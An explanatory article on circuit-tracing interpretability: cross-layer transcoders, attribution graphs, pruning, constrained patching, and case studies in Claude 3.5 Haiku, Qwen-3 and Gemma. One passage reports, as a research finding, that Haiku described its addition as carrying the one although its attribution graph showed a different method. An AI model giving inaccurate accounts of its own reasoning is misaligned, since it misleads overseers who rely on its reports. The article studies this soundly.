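In both CLTs, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a typical token. The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features, and more of them are active at each token, but its error is nearly twice as large. The substitute is therefore less accurate for the more capable model, which researchers have more reason to explain. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the missing part of each MLP output. This gives a local replacement model whose outputs exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

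### Later designs

Part of the reconstruction error comes from the transcoder's structure. While the same features stay active, a transcoder's output depends on x only through those features' encoder vectors. If ten features are active, the output can respond to changes in x along at most ten independent directions, far fewer than in a real MLP layer.

Paulo and colleagues address this with the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input to its output:

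TC(x) + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip can handle the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the rest to the features. Paulo and colleagues found that adding W_skip lowered the reconstruction error without making the features less interpretable. But W_skip is a large, dense matrix, so part of the layer's output no longer comes from features that anyone could label.

Another design replaces the features themselves. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), start from the way transcoders represent addition. The CLT for Haiku has separate features for narrow cases, such as adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation could cover many such cases. The new design therefore uses units that apply a transformation to the input:

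f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The function φ determines whether and how strongly unit t is active. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas the direction of unit t's output can vary with x through the matrix U_t V_t. To limit the number of parameters, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues restrict these matrices to a low rank, between 32 and 512 in their best runs, so each matrix can respond to only that many independent directions.

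In the middle layer of Haiku, the smallest mixtures gave a better combination of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures also matched the real layer's response to small input changes more closely than transcoders did, and transcoders became less faithful by this measure as they grew. However, one active unit of rank 512 can do far more than one active transcoder feature, so equal sparsity does not mean mixtures and transcoders are equally simple to understand.

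The mixtures also lose the main advantage of transcoders for tracing circuits. The units in a mixture have no fixed output direction, so researchers can't calculate a connection by multiplying an activation by one fixed weight. Researchers instead need SAEs to supply the features before and after the layer, and then have to label each connection with the units that carried it, which makes the graphs more unwieldy. Some units also seemed redundant, such as a "France" unit that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

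Zhuo and colleagues kept the cross-layer transcoder but changed how it selects active features. For each token, they rank the features of all layers together by how much each would write, and keep the top 360. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed exactly ten features per layer, the transcoder left more than 40 per cent of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4 per cent in the last layer. When they selected features across all layers together, layer 16 had about 14 active features and the last layer fewer than one on average.

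Overall, unexplained variance fell only slightly, from 27.64 to 27.07 per cent. A JumpReLU version did worse, with 32.17 per cent unexplained and 452 active features, but 41 per cent of its features were inactive throughout the final check. Its worse result may partly reflect how hard JumpReLU is to tune, since Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got their best CLTs for GPT-2 with it.

Making CLTs larger reduces their error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent of its value. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation, because they measured the trend only up to 32,768 features per layer. Still, it suggests that adding features alone will not soon make the substitute exact.

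### Open tools and the choice of what to optimize

Few groups could train transcoders for a whole model from scratch, so much of the later work relies on shared tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind released transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with and without skip connections. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of CLT parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless the software skips inactive features. To reduce computation further, McDougall and colleagues started each multi-layer model from features they had already trained for single layers, leaving out later features that were too similar to earlier ones. Anyone tracing circuits in the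 larger Gemma models with these tools has to use per-layer transcoders and accept longer paths.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs, labelling their features automatically and building attribution graphs. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. For this run, they compressed the model's stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which introduced an error of 12.5 per cent in the activations. Across GPT-2 and the Llama model, their CLTs explained only about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs.

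Lower reconstruction error doesn't always make a transcoder better for tracing circuits. Researchers often measure this with the replacement score, the share of the influence on an answer that they can trace back to the prompt through features alone. In GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but did not improve this score. They suspect the connections pass on errors from earlier layers. Fine-tuning transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's didn't improve the score either. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the JumpReLU version had the highest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, 0.589 against 0.617 for the shared-budget version. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths to follow. Draye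 and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they continued to train on reconstruction error.

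## How an attribution graph is built, read and tested

A replacement model that matches the original on only half of a set of test prompts can't reliably explain any one answer, so Ameisen and colleagues fit the replacement model to the single prompt whose answer they want to explain.

### The local replacement model

They run the original model on the prompt, record what it computes, and build the local replacement model in three steps:

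1. They replace every MLP layer with the cross-layer transcoder, as before.
2. They fix the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The error terms cancel the transcoder's reconstruction errors, so every layer receives the same input as in the original model and the logits match exactly. With the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

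An exact match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, so even an untrained transcoder would produce an exact match. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a function with a simpler one that agrees with it near a chosen point and diverges further away. For example, the line 6x − 9 and the function x² both equal 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1 they equal 9.6 and 9.61, but at x = 5 they equal 21 and 25.

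The comparison makes the local replacement model look slightly better than it is. A Taylor approximation of this kind has the right value and slope, but an error term corrects only the value. The line 2x with an error term of 3 also equals 9 at x = 3, but at 3.1 it gives 9.2. The local replacement model can therefore respond differently from the original model even to a small change. How similarly they respond is a question of mechanistic faithfulness, which researchers have to test by experiment.

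### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes what the local replacement model computes on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for a token of the prompt.
- A feature node stands for a feature that is active at a particular token, so a feature active at two tokens has two nodes.
- An error node stands for the part of an MLP output, at one layer and token, that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
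- An output node stands for a possible next token. Ameisen and colleagues include the most likely tokens until they cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, they usually needed fewer than three.

Edges lead from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. No edges lead into an error node, because the method doesn't explain what produced the missing part. Any explanation that traces an effect back to an error node has to stop there.

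The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and the weight w_{s→t} adds up all the linear paths from the source to the target. A path can run along the residual stream and through any number of attention heads, but not through another feature or MLP layer. In symbols,

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ e_t · P_ℓ d_s^ℓ

The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the residual stream. The vector d_s^ℓ is what the source writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix P_ℓ carries information from the source's token and layer ℓ to the target's token and layer. It is a sum over paths, each a product with one factor per layer. The factor is the identity matrix if the information stays where it is, or an attention weight times W_OV if a head moves it. The fixed normalization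 divisors rescale the result. This is the 2021 path expansion applied between features instead of from tokens to logits.

Because the paths include attention weights, w_{s→t} generally depends on the prompt. With per-layer transcoders, each feature writes at only one layer, so the sum over ℓ has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version for a Gemma 3 model that takes images and text.

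Everything between the features is linear, so a feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

If the transcoder has an encoder bias, the sum also includes that constant. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that these direct effects are exact, given the attention patterns and normalization divisors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, notes that decomposing the value before the threshold also helps explain features that stay off. Such a feature has an activation of zero, but decomposing its pre-activation still shows which inputs raised it and which lowered it.

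The software computes the edges into a target by running backwards through the frozen model once, starting from the target's encoder vector. This gives the target's sensitivity to every earlier layer and token. The dot product of that sensitivity with a source's output is the edge from that source. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and trace back only from the nodes that seem most influential.

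The nodes can be a model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes graphs of this kind, and Arora and colleagues also used MLP neurons for their circuits.

### A small graph worked by hand

The following is a much reduced version of the graph for the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers. Its five nodes are the embedding of "Dallas", an error node, a "Texas" feature, a "say Houston" feature and the output "Austin". Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so the table gives them the value 1.

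| Edge | Activation of source | Weight | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → "Texas" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Texas" → "say Houston" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| "Texas" → "Austin" | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Error → "Austin" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "say Houston" → "Austin" | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.1 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to 4, which is its activation if its threshold is below 4. Likewise, "say Houston" has an activation of 2. The edges into "Austin" add up to 6 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 8. This is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, because the method subtracts the average unembedding vector from the token's own.

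The last column normalizes the edges by dividing the absolute value of each edge by the total for its target, which is 10 for "Austin". The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" has a share of 0.2, but "Dallas" also acts through "Texas". To include such indirect effects, we multiply the shares along each path and add the products.

Let A now be the table of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and the total is

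B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges never lead backwards, so the series ends, in this case after A³. The row of B for "Austin" gives each node's influence on the answer:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.725 |
| "Texas" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
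| "say Houston" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For example, the two-step entry for "Dallas" is 0.75 × 0.6, for the path through "Texas". If a graph has several output nodes, their rows are averaged, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. All influence begins at an embedding or an error node, so the influence from "Dallas" and the influence from the error node add up to 1. The share from the prompt, 0.725, is the graph's replacement score.

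Influence measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The "say Houston" feature lowers the logit of "Austin", but it has the same influence as a feature that raises that logit by the same amount.

Pruning removes the less influential nodes. In the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published, the software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence is at most 80 per cent of the total. In this example the total is 1.8. "Dallas" and "Texas" account for 1.425, or 79 per cent, so they stay. Adding the error node would bring the figure to 94 per cent, so the software removes it, along with "say Houston". The software then normalizes the remaining edges again and removes the weakest, keeping about 98 per cent of the edges' influence. All three edges survive.

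In the simple graph that remains after pruning, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which leads to "Austin", and "Dallas" also leads directly to "Austin". The pruned graph does not show that more than a quarter of the influence came from an error node. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors, so pruning does not make an explanation look more complete.

Before pruning, an attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. The default pruning settings typically reduce nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained at the 80 per cent threshold and 236 at 95 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Influence has some experimental support, since it predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct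 edge to the output did.

### Labels and supernodes

After pruning, someone has to work out what the nodes mean. In the main example in "Circuit Tracing", the 18-layer research model completes the acronym of a fictional organization. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG".

Features near the input and the output are the easiest to label. One early feature is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize". A late feature is active on many different tokens that all come just before "dag", and it raises the logit of "dag" more than any other token's, so Ameisen and colleagues label it "say 'dag'". Features in the middle layers are harder to label, and the researchers sometimes also need to look at which other features they connect to. One middle feature is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. The team labels another only tentatively,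 as suppressing acronyms. The team sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

Many features have nearly the same role. In this prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three excite the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them by hand into one unit, a supernode. To compute the edge between two supernodes, they take the share of each target member's input that comes from the source and average these shares, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own supernode.

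Researchers group features partly because some features are narrower than the concepts of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To cover all twelve prompts, a single "say 'during'" node would therefore have to combine several features.

Grouping nodes into supernodes also involves judgement. The members of a supernode should generally excite each other and push later nodes in the same direction, but the right grouping depends on the prompt and the claim. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the team included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering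 technique to reduce the manual work.

In the finished diagram for the acronym, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These features feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which lead to the answer. "National" has little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

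Such a diagram is much tidier than the full graph, in which an error node is the third-largest input to one of the "say DA_" features. The diagrams also leave out necessary but routine features, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for.

### Constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its claims about the original model are hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing features in the original and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes the intervention harder to design. Their method, constrained patching, has three steps:

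1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose a layer at which the intervention will end. In a second run, replace each MLP output up to that layer with the recorded output plus the change in what the feature writes there.
3. After that layer, let the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual, and measure the effects.

The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout. A typical experiment multiplies every activation in a supernode by −1, so the change added at each layer is −2 times the features' original output to that layer.

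Using recorded outputs prevents double counting. Suppose a feature writes one unit to layer 2 and one to layer 3, and in the original model, layer 3 produces its unit in response to the one from layer 2. If we added both units while the MLP layers ran normally, layer 3 would also produce its own unit, giving two units at that layer instead of one.

The drawback is that the patch blocks indirect effects between features inside its range. The "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through features in layer 13 and later, and a patch that covers those layers holds these later features' contributions at their old values. As expected, interventions on "Analytics" worked best when they ended before layer 13. An alternative called iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, but errors can build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

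In the acronym example, reversing the "Group" supernode reduced the probability of "DAG" from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85 per cent, which keeps the letters "DA" but loses the G. The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" tested two parallel paths. According to the graph, one promotes sports in general and the other promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the other supernode.

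An intervention experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge, because with the attention patterns frozen, a change in one feature reaches the next through fixed weights. Confirmation is certain if the patch ends at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream. Indirect effects are a stronger test of the graph. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, but it may not weaken C or make the token less likely.

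The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the settings. For each supernode, they reported the end layer that suppressed the answer most. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer at a strength of −1, but a clear effect at −5. One reason may be that this supernode contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six. These experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

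Hanna and Ameisen used a different intervention to separate direct effects from indirect ones. They studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" when the next word should be, for example, "accountant". In prompts where a model should have chosen "an" but didn't, multiplying the "accountant" features by five greatly improved its performance. When they froze all the other features, so that only the direct effect on the output remained, the same change hurt performance as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore work partly through later features, as the graphs had indicated.

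Other researchers can run such experiments on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to any value. Anthropic announced the library's release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and said that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95". Addition is a useful test case because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation at the "=" token on a 100 × 100 grid. The patterns on the grid show what the features respond to:

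- Horizontal or vertical stripes mean that a feature depends on one of the numbers, such as whether it ends in 9.
- Diagonal stripes mean that it depends on the sum.
- Isolated points or a regular grid of points mean that it requires one condition on the first number and another on the second. The team calls these lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorized addition table.

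In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite a lookup feature for adding such numbers, written _6 + _9, where the underscore stands for any preceding digits. The lookup feature excites a feature for sums ending in 5.

Meanwhile, other features estimate the size of the sum. They represent the numbers roughly, for example as "about 30" or "about 59", and feed less precise lookup features, such as one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. These lookup features activate a feature for sums near 92. Some of the intermediate features are more precise than others, so the researchers' diagram divides this part into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path.

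The answer depends on both pathways. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. Together, the two results activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the correct answer.

The lookup features exist because no feature can recognize a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so if x and y are the numbers, its pre-activation has the form

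f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u and v are the contributions of each number and c is a constant. Suppose we want a feature that is active exactly when the sum is 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

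Using two steps avoids this constraint. A lookup feature can first require both a 6 and a 9, for instance if each contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then combine the outputs of several lookup features, such as _6 + _9 and _7 + _8. The same constraint applies to the original model's neurons, since they also add up their inputs before applying a nonlinear function. The model itself therefore plausibly needs an intermediate step, but it may not divide the work into the same lookup features as the transcoder.

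The interventions largely supported the graph. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 or 9 weakened the whole last-digit pathway, including the lookup feature and the feature for sums ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features "about 30" and "about 59" weakened the size pathway but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

When the researchers suppressed _6, the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed _9, it answered 91. Both answers are in the nineties, which supports the claim that a separate pathway handles the size of the sum. The model might have added the remaining digit to itself, which would explain the last digit of 98 because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 would then have produced 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

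Suppressing later features made the answer less precise. Without the _6 + _9 lookup feature, the model spread its predictions over a range of about five numbers. Without the feature for sums ending in 95, the range was wider, perhaps because the model was relying on the estimate of 92.

The structure extends beyond this one problem. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most connections made sense given the features' plots, with lookup features feeding the matching sum features. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied neurons instead of transcoder features, and also found that language models add by combining many rough rules. This agreement makes it less likely that the pathways are merely a product of the transcoder.

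The plots also exposed labelling mistakes. When the team had only ordinary text to examine, they mistook a _6 + _9 feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. The grid showed that the feature responded to particular pairs of last digits, not to other pairs with the same sum. Researchers can't list every possible input for a feature that represents something like a harmful request, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to notice.

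## What attribution graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and later models

Researchers ran every possible input for addition, but they can't do this for most of the behaviours that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as finding a rhyme or declining to answer. The evidence for the attribution graphs of these behaviours comes mainly from interventions on a small number of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues call Haiku "a frontier model". It was Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Anthropic released it in October 2024 and still offered it when the work appeared in March 2025. So "frontier" here meant a commercial model in current use that was far more capable than GPT-2, but not the most capable model of its time.

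Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases because the graphs had revealed something interesting. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, not as a typical sample. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not fit the labels to the results. They also give most weight to changes in the model's output, because constrained patching guarantees some of the effects on intermediate features.

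### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" excites "Texas" features, and the word "capital" excites a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group then both excite "say Austin" features.

The interventions on "Dallas" and the swap to California, described earlier, tested the first line. Lindsey and colleagues tested the second in the same way. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but left "Texas" largely unchanged, and suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Replacing "Texas" with features for places that are not US states also worked, but in some cases they had to inject the new features more strongly, perhaps because these fit less naturally into this circuit.

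These experiments show that Haiku represents the place separately from the request for a capital, and that changing the place is enough to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues infer that on the unaltered prompt, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The swaps support this inference, but they don't measure how much each route contributes without intervention.

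### Planning a rhyme

Asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break before the second line. There, features for the rhyming sound excited features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn excited "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

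To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. They also traced the word "like", in the middle of the line, and found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

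So features at the line break influence both the last word and the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku plans, holding several candidates at once and working backwards from the one it will use. The injections are weaker evidence for this than the suppression of "rabbit", because the model had not picked the injected words itself. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." That line leads naturally to its last word but does not rhyme with "light", so the injected feature overrode the rhyme scheme that the planning was meant to satisfy.

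The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan.

### Known names and "can't answer" features

Michael Batkin is not a known sportsman. When a user asks Haiku which sport he plays, it apologizes and says it has no record of him. Without the usual chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. Training the model as an assistant must therefore have added something that stops it from guessing.

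According to the graph, a group of "can't answer" features leads the model to decline a question about an unfamiliar name. Features that respond to the chat format in general excite this group directly, which suggests that it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite it further. On a question about Michael Jordan, the same group was weaker or inactive. The Jordan features activated features for known people and known answers, which inhibited the group.

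Switching on the "known answer" features made Haiku guess a sport for Batkin, as expected from the graph. The guess seemed random, and in some runs it was chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' activity on the original prompts to produce interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

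Attribution graphs also suggest how some hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them led the model to refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, Haiku replied that it couldn't name a paper. None of those features were active, and switching them on made it invent one.

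The interventions show that changing these features can turn a refusal into a guess or a guess into a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues infer from one natural example that Haiku guessed because it recognized Karpathy's name, and they word this explanation cautiously. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues independently supports part of this account. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model answers.

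### Antonyms and diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared features for smallness and for antonyms, while separate features tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, though the synonym features had to be set to about four times their original strength before this began to work. The model still isn't neutral between languages, because the shared features often promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

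In a medical example, Haiku had to suggest one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and it chose visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Suppressing these features made the model ask about decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis represented in the graph, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

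For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish two heart conditions, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for one of them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses at all. Haiku's own explanation would not be reliable evidence either, since it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one when its attribution graph showed a different method.

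### A stricter test of planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning). Finding a feature for a later word therefore does not by itself prove that a model is planning.

For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This meets the first condition. To meet the second, the "Austin" representation would also have to cause the model to output "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require identifying the capital.

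Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The "accountant" example comes from their simplest task, in which a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and must say "an". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The difference was in the rarer "an":

| Parameters | Chose "an" when it was correct | "Accountant"-type features on these prompts |
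|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, improving with size | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
| 14 billion | More than 80 per cent of the time | Many active on both |

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the failures, because on a similar task with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a". Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help on the prompts the models had failed. Together with the earlier interventions on "accountant", this is good evidence of planning one word ahead. A Spanish version, in which the models had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful.

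Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. They generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its graphs suggest that it begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, attention heads bring forward features for the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

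The researchers then steered the models at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for that line's rhyme and amplifying the features for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, so they met the first condition. The words before the rhyme also changed.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether those words prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both lines while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the new wording had not made the rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lacked strong backward planning.

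This test requires stronger evidence than Lindsey and colleagues relied on for Haiku, which consisted of changes in wording and sample lines that seem to lead up to the injected word. In Qwen-3 the wording also changed, but the changes didn't help the rhyme. Haiku may still plan in the stricter sense, and its intermediate graph for "like" suggests that it does. But the comparison involves different models, transcoders and tests, so we can't attribute the contrast to model size alone.

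Qwen-3 models showed early signs of backward planning over short phrases. In some couplet graphs, a feature such as "say night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features on 100 passages from simple stories, the larger models more often adapted the surrounding words to fit. These features occurred in a small minority of couplets, and the effect of steering depended heavily on its strength.

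### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because they can't inspect its weights, but they can look for similar mechanisms in open-weight models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) reports such work by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own software for it.

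The Dallas result carried over best. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B ran from "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, with shortcuts from "Dallas". Because both routes appear in a much weaker model from another company, they are less likely to be peculiar to Haiku or its transcoder.

Other work found mechanisms that the Haiku study had not covered. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They identified features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and intervening on those features changed how the model continued.

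How models find rhymes was less clear. To rhyme with "bent", they seemed to combine a dedicated "-ent" feature with others for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues don't know whether the models really combine such rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature into several. They describe the graphs as generally sensible, but with some pieces missing and others that nobody could interpret. They also found the behaviours of small models less exciting than Haiku's.

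*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to images, using the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switching on those from a matching graph for Earth changed later features and the output to ones related to Earth. Swapping Texas for California had changed Haiku's answer in a similar way.

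They also traced a common error in which a model shown a six-fingered hand counts five fingers. In the graph, features for hands in general strongly activated "five", while visual features for the digit 6 stayed about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. This suggests that the model's expectations about hands outweigh its ability to count.

These interventions are weaker evidence than the ones on Haiku. The researchers ran them on the model with its MLP layers replaced by transcoders, and judged the results by inspection. The interventions therefore confirm that the features have the expected effects in the substitute model, but not that the original model would respond the same way. For tasks such as image arithmetic, the researchers also found it hard to distinguish features that do the calculation from features that represent its result.

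### Use on newer Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capability and safety tests, with each major model. The *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes attribution graphs among its tools for investigating unwanted behaviour. These graphs used weakly causal crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary whose features span several layers, in place of the earlier cross-layer transcoders. They followed the work of Kamath and colleagues on attention.

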